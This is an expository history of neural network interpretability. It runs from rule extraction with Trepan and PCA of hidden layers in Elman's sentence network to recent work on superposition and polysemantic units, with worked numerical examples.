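Some of the trees that Craven prints contain tests that are hard to name. One such tree predicts whether a stretch of DNA codes for a protein, based on which three-letter DNA words, or codons, occur in it. The tree has only two tests. The first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold, and the second requires at least 14 of 28 others.

The first list includes the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA. A biologist would recognise these as stop codons, which mark where a cell stops building a protein, so it makes sense that their absence counts towards "coding". But the list has ten other conditions, and a stretch can pass the test with two of the three stop codons present. The second list has no obvious theme.

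The first test in a tree for heart disease is whether at least 4 of 10 conditions hold. A normal electrocardiogram and high blood sugar both count towards the total. A doctor would understand each condition but would probably wonder why these two count in the same direction.

A test of this form works like a threshold unit with equal weights. It combines several inputs into one yes-or-no value, and the rest of the tree uses only that value. Trepan thus replaces the network's hidden units with a few units of its own. It chooses them for how well they help to separate the network's answers, so they may not match any concept that people have a word for. The tree is still easier to understand than a typical network, because it has only a few such tests and each one refers directly to named inputs. But a method that looks only at a network's inputs and outputs can still produce intermediate steps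 that have no names.

### What the network's answers leave out

A global method can't distinguish two networks that give the same answers. The first photo network had no hidden unit for "dog" or for "night", while another network with the same outputs could have one for each. For the label "dog", Trepan would return the same single test for both networks, which checks whether the photo shows a dog. That test describes perfectly when the network gives the label, but not how the network arrives at it.

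A faithful tree may be enough for someone who wants to know when to trust a diagnosis, or which DNA sequences a network accepts. But it is of little use to someone who wants to know which units to change to correct a mistake, or which part of the network would help with a new task. A tree with imperfect fidelity may also give the network's answer for a different reason, and differ from the network on cases that nobody has tried.

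Craven notes that one could apply Trepan to the parts of a network, to learn "how a hypothesis was represented, instead of what the hypothesis represented". One could extract a separate tree for each hidden unit. These trees would again describe things without names, though they might be shorter than ordinary rules. Alternatively, one could extract a single tree that describes when all the units in a chosen group are highly active.

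The second idea fits Craven's own account of distributed codes much better. If a concept is a pattern across five units, one tree could describe the pattern. Somebody would still have to find the right group of units, and a concept that depends on graded activities could be lost when Trepan divides them into "high" and "not high". Craven mentions the idea in one sentence and doesn't report trying it.

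Craven considers individual units again when he discusses future work on networks built from experts' rules. He suggests that a local method might suit the units that still correspond to those rules, and that a global method might suit the rest. Citing 1995 work by Opitz, he says that in many cases much of such a network is as opaque after training as an ordinary one. This counts against Towell and Shavlik's view that the meanings of units are usually quite stable, although Craven doesn't say how many units had lost their meanings.

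### How widely researchers recognised the problem

Thrun put distributed representations in the title of his paper and cited seven earlier works as examples of the unit-by-unit approach, so he clearly thought most of the field had chosen a method unsuited to such representations. Both he and Craven treat distributed codes as a familiar idea.

However, critics of local methods did not usually cite distributed codes. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a shorter account of Trepan, Craven and Shavlik criticise earlier work for requiring special networks, treating hidden units as simple on/off switches, or producing rule sets that are too long. They don't mention distributed codes, even though their own method ignores the hidden units altogether.

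The standards researchers used to judge extraction methods also gave the problem little prominence. Craven uses four: comprehensibility, fidelity, scalability (whether a method copes with large networks) and generality (whether it works on many kinds of network). A mixed hidden unit should count against comprehensibility, but he measures comprehensibility by counting tests and conditions. A researcher could score a method on all four standards, or on the overlapping ones in the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, without asking whether a hidden unit stood for one concept or several.

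Thrun and Craven treated a distributed code mainly as a reason not to analyse the hidden units. Neither examined which concepts shared a unit, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg's remark about NETtalk, made seven years before Thrun's paper, was still the more direct observation. Other researchers were meanwhile looking for structure in the activity of whole hidden layers. Craven credits them with recognising that patterns across units may represent the features a network has learned, but he discusses their work separately from rule extraction because it doesn't completely describe what a network does.

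## Reading patterns across hidden units, 1989–1997

Thrun and Craven avoided the naming problem by leaving the hidden units out of their descriptions. Other researchers, many of them building models of language and thought, kept studying the hidden layer but stopped trying to interpret it one unit at a time. They recorded the activity of the whole layer for many inputs and looked for groups or directions in activation space that a person could name. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's clustering of NETtalk's hidden-layer activity was an early example.

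*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) explains why a distributed code needs to be analysed along axes other than the individual hidden units. The dimensions that matter "cut across, to some degree, the dimensions picked out by the hidden units". Elman assumed that these dimensions exist and tried to find them with a standard statistical method, while some of his contemporaries took the mismatch to mean that nobody could analyse such a code.

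### Finding new axes with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Elman froze the trained network's weights, ran the training examples through it and saved the activity of every hidden unit. He then calculated the covariance of each pair of units, which is the average of

(activity of unit i − its mean) × (activity of unit j − its mean)

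The covariance is positive if the two units tend to be high together. For a unit paired with itself, it is simply the variance. Arranged in a square table, these numbers form a matrix S, and the components are the directions v that satisfy

S v = λ v

where λ is the variance of the points along v. The first component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later one has the largest variance still available at right angles to those before it.

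The two graded units of the second photo network, h1 = (p + q)/√2 and h2 = (p − q)/√2, make a small example. Suppose the collection has twenty photos: nine of a dog by day, one of a dog at night, one night photo without a dog, and nine with neither. Each unit then has a variance of 0.17, and their covariance is 0.08. Along a direction at an angle θ to the h1 axis, the variance is

0.17 + 0.08 sin 2θ

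The variance is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.25, and smallest at −45 degrees, where it is 0.09. The first component is therefore (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals p, and the second is (h1 − h2)/√2, which equals q. These components match "dog" and "night", although the calculation used no information about either concept.

With other photos, the same network gives different components.

| Neither | Dog by day | Night, no dog | Dog at night | Variance of h1 | Variance of h2 | Covariance | First component |
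|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | p |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | none (all directions tie) |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | h1, a mixture of p and q |

In the second collection, dogs and night are equally common and independent, so no direction has more variance than any other. In the third, most dogs appear at night, and PCA returns the same two mixed units the reader was trying to avoid. PCA components depend on how a particular set of examples varies, and this may not match the concepts.

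Components have two other limits, both geometrical. They are always at right angles to each other, so they can't align with both the "dog" and "night" directions in the first photo network, which are 60 degrees apart. A layer of n units has at most n components, a limit that later methods removed by allowing more features than units.

### Elman's sentence network

Elman used PCA on a simple recurrent network. The hidden layer of such a network receives each new word along with a copy of its own activity from the previous word, which serves as a memory. The network received sentences one word at a time and was trained to predict the next word. Each of the 23 items in its vocabulary had its own input unit, so the input did not mark words as nouns, verbs or plurals.

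The sentences came from a small artificial grammar. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs required an object and others could not take one, and a relative clause could separate a subject from its verb, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The network learned only when Elman started with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. After this training, its predictions on new sentences were close to the true probabilities of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.852 (1 would mean identical proportions).

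Once he had found the components, Elman plotted the state of the 70-unit hidden layer after each word, so that a sentence became a path through activation space. The second component helped mark whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two paths stayed apart along this component throughout the relative clause and met at the main verb, after which the network no longer needed the subject's number.

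The fourth component separated nouns from verbs. The first and third together separated subjects from objects and distinguished among "chases", which needs an object; "sees", which may have one; and "walks", which can't. On a plot of the first and eleventh components, a relative clause followed the same path as a main clause but in a shifted position. A second relative clause inside the first shifted the path again, so the position showed how deeply a clause was embedded. The pattern degraded after about three levels.

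These principal components are feature directions in the modern sense, since each is a weighted sum of the units and can point in any direction. Elman needed the eleventh component to see the embedding, although the hidden activations varied more along ten others, which illustrates how loosely a direction's variance is related to its usefulness.

He chose which components to plot by looking for ones that separated carefully matched sentences. This is a reasonable way to explore 70 dimensions, but components chosen this way are more likely to give a readable plot than components picked in advance. He reports that the embedding pattern held for every sentence of the same grammatical form.

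Elman also didn't alter the activity along the second component to see whether the network would then predict the wrong form of the verb. This test would have been useful because a distinction can be visible in the hidden layer without affecting the predictions. Elman's network, for example, kept two successive relative clauses distinct in that layer even though the task did not require it.

### The effective number of hidden units

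Elman points out that the variances of the components also give a rough estimate of how many hidden units the task needs. This effective number of hidden units, the subject of Weigend's *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (1993), can be much smaller than the number in the layer.

The seven dog detectors show how this can happen. Suppose half the photos contain a dog, and each detector is wrong in 10 per cent of photos, independently of the others. Each detector then has a variance of 0.25, and each pair a covariance of 0.16. The first component weights all seven units equally and has a variance of 0.25 + 6 × 0.16 = 1.21, which is 69 per cent of the total. The other six each have a variance of 0.09, about 5 per cent of the total, and reflect only the detectors' separate mistakes. PCA handles this kind of spreading well because a single component carries the concept, and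 that component is the same sum that the rule "at least 4 of 7" uses.

Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, counts dimensions in the weights instead of the activities. If a layer's incoming weights form a matrix W, its rank R is the largest number of rows one can pick so that none of them is a weighted sum of the other rows picked. The matrix can then be split into two:

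W = U V

This is equivalent to inserting a virtual layer of R linear units, with V leading into it and U leading out. For example, four inputs might feed three hidden units whose weighted sums are x1 + x3, x2 + x4 and x1 + x2 + x3 + x4. The third sum is the total of the first two, so the rank is 2, and two virtual units that compute x1 + x3 and x2 + x4 pass on everything the hidden layer receives.

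Kruschke calls a layer a bottleneck if its rank, R, is smaller than the number of units in the layer below. The bottleneck is local if the layer has only R units and distributed if it has more. Bottlenecks can help a network generalize because they discard some of the variation in its inputs. But removing units to create one makes the network depend more on each remaining unit and increases its sensitivity to noise and damage. Kruschke therefore proposed a training method that keeps all the units but makes similar units more similar and dissimilar units more different, until they form clusters in a low-dimensional space.

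His method deliberately spreads information across units. A program that wrote one rule per unit would produce many near-copies of the same rule for such a layer, whereas a reader who knew about the clusters could describe each cluster once. But the rank gives only the number of virtual units, not their meaning. In the example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 and x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 would work as well as the original pair, because each pair can be calculated from the other, so someone still has to decide which two axes to read.

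### Sanger's contribution analysis

A hidden unit can vary a great deal and still have little influence on the answer, if its outgoing weights are small. PCA of the activities can't detect this. In 1989 Sanger proposed analysing contributions instead:

contribution = activity × outgoing weight × sign of the target

The sign is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. A unit with an activity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 contributes only 0.09 to an output that should be on, while one with an activity of 0.2 and a weight of 5 contributes 1.

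Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* describes how Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk. He arranged the contributions in a three-dimensional array, with one dimension each for outputs, hidden units and input patterns, and ran PCA on two-dimensional slices of it. A slice for one output shows which hidden units help produce it, and a slice for one hidden unit shows the different functions it serves. These two kinds of slice correspond closely to spreading and mixing, so Sanger's method could examine both in the same network.

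Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units one at a time during training. These networks also connect inputs directly to outputs, so the hidden activities alone do not fully account for the outputs. One task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals of 97 points each. The components showed that the networks treated each point on one spiral like its mirror image on the other, but did not reveal how the networks told the spirals apart.

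Part of the trouble came from multiplying each contribution by the sign of the target. Mirror-image points have opposite targets, so this can make opposite contributions look the same. Another part came from the usual practice of standardizing the data, which means subtracting each contribution's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a unit with activity a has an outgoing weight w, the standard deviation of wa is |w| times that of a. Dividing by it cancels the size of the weight, and including that size was the reason for analysing contributions.

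A later study by Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, left out both steps. Two components now separated the spirals for all but 22 of the 194 points, and two others followed the points' horizontal and vertical positions.

They found similar improvements on an arithmetic task, in which a network compared the sum or product of two numbers with a third. The first component explained 51.1 per cent of the variance and separated "greater than" from "less than". The second explained 20.2 per cent and separated addition from multiplication. When they had standardized the contributions, these distinctions were spread across several components.

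The apparent meaning of a component therefore depends on how the researcher prepares the data. Shultz and colleagues preferred the version that gave the clearest picture, and they knew from the start what each problem involved. They had a better argument for their choice on the spirals problem, because the networks did tell the spirals apart and an analysis that doesn't show this must be incomplete. On an unfamiliar problem, a researcher might have no such check and could choose the version that best fits their expectations.

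They then used a procedure called varimax to rotate the components toward axes that depend strongly on a few contributions and weakly on the rest, because such axes are easier to interpret. The final axes were thus a compromise between following the variance and being readable.

### Testing the methods on a reading network

Most of these studies applied one method to one network. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* compared several methods on a single network that had learned to read English words aloud. The network resembled NETtalk but had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required. Bullinaria wanted a highly distributed code that would survive the loss of any single unit, so that he could model the effects of brain damage. The network correctly pronounced all 2,998 training words, including irregular ones, and 98.8 per cent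 of a standard set of 166 made-up words.

Clustering the average patterns for 65 letter-to-sound correspondences gave sensible groups that mostly separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. Clustering single words gave less sensible groups. "Pint" was grouped with "tint", and "give" with "gibe", although the network pronounced all four words correctly. A reader of the diagram would conclude that the network had learned the regular spelling rules but missed the exceptions. The distances between the words were also nearly equal, so the groups had little basis.

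PCA misplaced many of the same words. The first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but the first three accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance in the layer of 300 hidden units, and 38 per cent in a version with 30. A plot of two or three components therefore omits most of the variance in either layer, and these percentages don't show that 30 units would have been enough.

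Bullinaria next looked for a direction that would separate the short "i" of "hit" from the long "i" of "pint". He used discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which two groups differ most relative to the spread of all the points. With 160 words, it separated the groups perfectly, but it did equally well when he assigned the words to the groups at random, because with 300 dimensions and only 160 points, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

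More data did not solve the problem. Bullinaria adjusted the direction step by step until it correctly classified all 14,766 real and made-up words. The words near the dividing line were still not the ones for which the network's output was borderline, and the same procedure could again separate random groups. But the procedure could not separate random groups in the 30-unit network, so testing random groups gives some idea of when to distrust a direction.

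He got a better direction from the network's own weights. An output unit's incoming weights define a direction in activation space, and the position along it determines how active the output is. Each of the 38 speech sounds had one such direction, and these were close to perpendicular, with an average angle of 84 degrees. The "short i" direction had words with a short "i" on its positive side and words without it on its negative side.

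Bullinaria also used these output-weight projections to check the directions he had found by discriminant analysis. In the 300-unit network, the original direction was 113 degrees away from the one the network used to distinguish the two vowels, and the adjusted one was 63 degrees away. In the 30-unit network, the differences were 24 and 3 degrees. A direction can thus classify thousands of examples correctly and still be far from the one the network uses, especially in a layer with many spare units.

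In the photo network, the weights of output P give the direction (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals p whichever photos are in the collection, so output weights don't depend on the examples as PCA does. They can also help explain how a network fails. When Bullinaria shrank all the weights to simulate damage, the words drifted in roughly parallel lines, and those closest to the dividing line between two sounds crossed it first. These were mainly uncommon irregular words, which the network then pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake.

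The projections take their names from the network's outputs, so they can show how close "pint" comes to having a short vowel, but not an intermediate concept that has no output, such as "the final e lengthens the vowel". Bullinaria also notes that they are much harder to use when an output concept is itself spread over several units.

Bullinaria found that contributions can measure how much a network depends on individual units. He divided a single contribution to an output by the total of all contributions to it, including the bias. If the ratio is above 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the total and usually changes the answer. In the vote of the seven dog detectors, where each weight is 1 and the bias is −3.5, the ratio for an active detector is 1/3.5, or 0.29, when all seven are on, and 1/0.5, or 2, when only four are. In a simpler model that Bullinaria studied with Chater,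 every input pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1 when the network was as small as possible, but no pattern did in networks with more than about 150 hidden units.

### Why the patterns seldom became rules

In the photo network, a rule can use a component instead of the meaningless units, as in "P is on if the first component is above 0.5". This is short, correct and easy to name, at least for the first collection of photos. A similar rule for Elman's network might be that the next main verb will be plural if the second component is on the plural side. Elman didn't write such rules, and neither Bullinaria nor Shultz and his co-workers turned their directions into rules.

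Elman wanted to know whether a network could represent grammatical structure at all, and Bullinaria wanted to explain reading and its disorders. A plot of hidden-unit activations was enough for these purposes, but rule extraction requires a description that gives an output for every input.

The rules would also have been difficult to write. Elman showed that two matched sentences differ along the second component at the same point. A rule would need one fixed value that separates singular from plural subjects in all sentences and after every word, and he did not show that such a value exists. The rule would also have to state which inputs put the layer on one side of that value. This is simple in the photo example because the hidden units are linear. In Elman's network, each of the 70 units applies a nonlinear function before the component adds up their outputs, and each output also depends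 on all the earlier words. The condition for a component could easily be longer than that for a single unit.

A study by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, which Elman describes, came closer to producing a set of rules. They trained a recurrent network on sequences generated by a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The network's hidden patterns corresponded to the machine's states, so a reader could describe the network's behaviour with rules such as "in state A, after this symbol, go to state B". But the researchers already knew which machine to look for. The hidden patterns also varied within a state depending on the route to it, and a list of the machine's rules would omit this variation.

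Elman doubted that ordinary if-then rules were the right form for describing what a network has learned. He argued that calling a network's rules "implicit" often means only that nobody can yet describe them. He expected methods such as PCA to lead to new notations for these rules, possibly very different from the if-then rules of earlier programs, but he did not propose one himself.

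## Superposition: storing more features than there are units

Principal component analysis finds at most as many directions as a layer has units. Since 2020, researchers have explored the idea that a layer can store many more features than it has units, and that this causes single units to respond to unrelated things.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its units responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out whether these images share some subtle feature, they used feature visualization, which changes an image step by step to make a unit as active as possible. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

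Their definition requires the triggers to be unrelated, a point that Craven had left open. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads facing either left or right, but it isn't polysemantic, because "dog head" covers both cases. Polysemantic units also make the weights between units hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

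Olah and colleagues also traced one case of mixing through the network. A unit in one layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit detects only cars. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves units, because a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. The network had a clean car signal before mixing it with dogs, so the mixing wasn't a failure to distinguish the two. But one circuit can't establish that a shortage of units caused it.

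### A network whose features are known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to check how a layer stores them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training small networks on artificial data. Each input is a list of n numbers, x, and each number is one feature. The network has to pass the list through m hidden units, usually fewer than n, and then reconstruct it:

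h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per hidden unit and one column per feature. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in activation space. To read the features, the network multiplies the hidden activity h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged. This measures how far h extends along each feature's direction. The network then adds a bias, b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

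Two properties of the data turn out to matter. The first is sparsity, S, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. (When it isn't zero, it takes a random value between 0 and 1.) The second is importance, Iᵢ, which determines how heavily an error on feature i counts in training:

error = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In a photo classifier, a floppy ear might be an important feature because it helps tell dog breeds apart, while many other features would barely improve its answers.

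### Three features at 120 degrees

The smallest case that needs more than one hidden unit has three features and two units. Let the three directions be 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. With the biases at zero, the network gives these results.

| Active features | Hidden activity | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
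|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it pushes the other two readings below zero, and ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers the feature exactly. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading. If both have a value of 1, both readings are 0.5. If one is weaker, its reading can fall to zero, as when values of 1 and 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and 0.

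The first hidden unit computes x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.5x3, and the second computes 0.87x2 − 0.87x3. For inputs of 0 or 1, the first is positive when x1 is 1 and x2 and x3 are not both 1, and the second is positive when x2 is 1 and x3 is 0. Both rules are correct, but neither unit represents a single feature.

The rotated "dog" and "night" units were also mixed, but turning the axes gave each concept its own axis. No rotation can do this for the triangle, which has three features and only two axes. The triangle also loses information, because the hidden activity is the same when all three features are active as when none is. Elhage and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether W loses information in this way, which formally means that WᵀW has no inverse. Someone reading the hidden layer can recover the features only by assuming that few of them are active at once.

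Whether the triangle is worth its errors depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, all three are equally important, and each is active independently with probability p. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), at a squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability p³, at a squared error of 3. The average error is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give each of two features its own unit and always output the average value, p, for the third. Its average error would then be p − p². The two arrangements have equal error when p is one third. If each feature is active in a tenth of cases, the triangle's error is 0.0165 and the alternative's is 0.09. If each is active in half of all cases, the triangle's error is more than twice the alternative's.

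### Why a linear network keeps only the leading features

Without ReLU, the network has nothing to remove the negative disturbances. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show what training then minimizes:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

The first sum penalizes leaving features out. The second penalizes interference between features whose directions are not perpendicular, and because it squares each dot product, −0.5 adds as much to the loss as +0.5. For three equally important features, the triangle has a loss of 0 from the first sum and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 from the second. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of only 1. Shortening the triangle's three directions can lower its loss to 1, but no further. A linear network therefore never gains by storing more features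 than it has units. When features differ in importance, it keeps the m most important, much as PCA keeps the directions of largest variance.

With ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. In a regular pentagon, which fits five features into two units, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a full-strength feature raises its neighbours' readings by 0.31. The bias brings those readings back to zero, and slightly larger weights compensate for its effect on the active feature's own reading. When features are sparse, inputs with one active feature are more common relative to inputs with several, so avoiding error on them reduces the total error more.

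In layers with many units, interference can be much smaller than in a plane. Two directions chosen at random among 1,000 units typically have a product of only about 0.03. The room is not unlimited, though. Using results from compressed sensing, a field that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues argue that m must grow at least in proportion to

n (1 − S) log(1 / (1 − S))

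For a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of units. If each feature occurs in one case in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the upper limit on their number rises nearly sevenfold.

### What the trained networks did

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained largely behaved as this reasoning suggests. With five features of differing importance and two hidden units, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. A network trained at 80 per cent sparsity stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. One trained at 90 per cent sparsity arranged all five in a pentagon. In larger networks, the less important features were the first to share dimensions.

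Next they reduced the problem to two features and one hidden unit, and varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The unit can store only the first feature, only the second, or both, with one as positive activity and the other as negative. If both are stored, they cancel when equally active. The best option changed abruptly at certain values, which they compared to a phase change such as water freezing. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who repeated the experiment, found another solution for features that are both common and important, in which the unit adds them together, so they can't be distinguished.

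To measure how much room a feature gets, they define its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so each feature has two thirds of a dimension and the three together use up both units. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the values clustered at a few fractions, such as 3/4 (four features forming a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair) and 2/5 (a pentagon). Small groups of features shared a few dimensions and were perpendicular to other groups, which limits how many features can interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues found this geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that some of it is specific to their model.

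Features in real data are rarely independent. When two features always occurred together, the networks tended to store them at right angles or, failing that, side by side. When there was too little room for either, they stored only the combination (a + b)/√2, as PCA would. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This fits the car signal in InceptionV1, which shared units with a feature that rarely occurs with it, although nobody measured how often they do occur together.

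Superposition also made the networks easier to fool. An attacker can change many inputs slightly so that their interference adds up in the output for one feature. Vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed, but Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that superposition explains the same weakness in practical systems.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of the basic results. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) later used the same small network to test a new method of decomposing networks, because this network's correct decomposition is known.

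### When the hidden units have their own threshold

The hidden layer in these experiments is linear, so rotating it doesn't change the network's output, and asking what a single unit means makes little sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied ReLU to each hidden unit. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five hidden units and examined the best one.

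| How often each feature is active | Units with one feature | Units with several | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the bottom row, each feature activates a different pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them, so every unit responds to four features. A rule for one unit would have to list all four, while a rule for a pair would identify one feature. This closely resembles Hinton and colleagues' coarse coding, with pairs of units in place of overlapping circular zones.

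The network gains nothing from ReLU in this task, since it only has to copy its inputs. In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues had the network calculate the absolute value of every feature, which it can do with two units per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Forty hidden units can calculate 20 absolute values in this way, but the network received 100 features. When each feature was active in at least 30 per cent of cases, every unit handled just one feature. At 10 per cent a few units were slightly mixed, at 1 per cent some units handled one feature and others were mixed, and at 0.1 per cent all were highly mixed. The network can thus calculate with features in superposition as well as store them, though not perfectly.

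Many of the partly mixed units had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a unit's strongest responses nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker responses come from a variety of features. A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate the unit most would name it after its main feature and miss the others.

### Capacity as a budget

Elhage and colleagues observed that some features got a dimension of their own, some shared dimensions and some were not represented. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They call a feature's dimensionality its capacity, and total capacity cannot exceed the number of units. When the error is as low as possible, adding capacity to any of the features that share dimensions would reduce the error at the same rate, λ. A feature gets no capacity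 if even the first small amount would reduce the error at a lower rate than λ, and a whole dimension if the last small amount still reduces it at a higher rate.

They worked this out exactly for a network that has to calculate v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … with fewer units than features. A feature with importance v shares capacity if

2λ / (k − 1) < v < λ

Here k is the kurtosis, which is large when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. With λ at 1 and k at 11, features with an importance between 0.2 and 1 share dimensions, those above get a dimension each, and those below are not represented. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. For a feature that is zero when inactive and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, the kurtosis is 1 divided by the fraction of cases in which it is active. Such a feature can share dimensions only if it is active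 in less than a third of cases. This is the same threshold as for the three on/off features, although the task is different.

The theory predicts how much capacity each feature gets, but not whether it gets its own unit. This network's output depends only on the sum of the squared hidden activities, so rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotation as a separate cause of polysemantic units but don't analyze it. Adding units, as Towell and Shavlik recommended, increases the total capacity.

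### Mixing by chance

Enlarging the layer doesn't always separate the features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a unit can come to represent several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Their network resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but training also penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. Under this penalty, a feature's larger weights win out over its smaller ones until only one remains. Each feature therefore usually ends up on the unit where it happened to have the largest weight at the start, which can be the same unit for two features.

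Two features that start with their largest weights on the same unit may have weights of opposite sign. One then makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. ReLU removes the resulting interference, so the network makes no errors and training has no reason to move either feature. The chance that two features share a unit in this way is 1/m × 1/2, and n features form about n²/2 pairs, which gives roughly

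n² / (4m)

mixed units. With 256 features and 256 units, this predicts 64 mixed units. With 4,096 units, 16 times as many as there are features, it still predicts four. The experiments came close to these predictions.

Each training input contained only one feature, and the result probably depends on this. If two features sometimes occurred together, they would cancel in the shared unit, and training would tend to separate them to reduce the resulting errors. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for features that almost never occur together. It also mostly produces units with two features each, whereas NETtalk's units seem to have taken part in many more regularities.

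Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the hidden units can produce mixing even without a shortage of units. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related hypothesis that training methods such as dropout, which randomly switches units off, encourage a network to store features redundantly across several units. A rotated code could also produce mixing.

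These causes call for different remedies. Choosing new axes corrects a rotation. Adding units relieves a shortage, but it separates features paired by chance only slowly, and a different starting point or penalty might work better for those. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another review, concludes that a unit's mixed responses alone do not reveal the cause. To show that a layer of m units stores more than m features, a researcher has to recover more than m features from it by a stated method. Textbook accounts can blur the distinction between causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a unit is polysemantic because its axis "need not match the feature directions chosen by training", which is true of both superposition and rotation.

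### Composition and superposition

In a 2023 note, Olah uses a counting argument to explain why superposition competes with composition, the free combination of features such as colour and shape. Four on/off units have 16 patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination need all 16, leaving none for a fifth. If only one feature can be present at a time, the same 16 patterns can represent 16 features.

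A layer can sometimes store more features than it has units if only a few features can be active at once. For example, if at most two of five features can be active together, there are 16 possible combinations: one with no features, five with a single feature and ten with a pair. Four on/off units have exactly 16 patterns, so the five features just fit. This count gives only an upper limit on how many features the units can store, because the next layer also has to read the features with weighted sums. If each coloured shape is given an arbitrary pattern, usually no weighted sum picks out everything green.

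The trade-off means that generalization and economy, the two benefits that Hinton and colleagues claimed for distributed codes, work against each other to some extent. Olah doesn't claim that the distinction between composition and superposition is new, and he warns that he may have missed earlier work on neural coding or connectionism. Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and connect it with compressed sensing and with neuroscientists' work on distributed and population codes. They describe their own contribution as a direct demonstration in artificial networks and a theory of when it happens. Their review of related work doesn't mention rule extraction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) credits Hinton with a 1981 discussion of units that respond to several features, and adds that neuroscientists usually call this "mixed selectivity".

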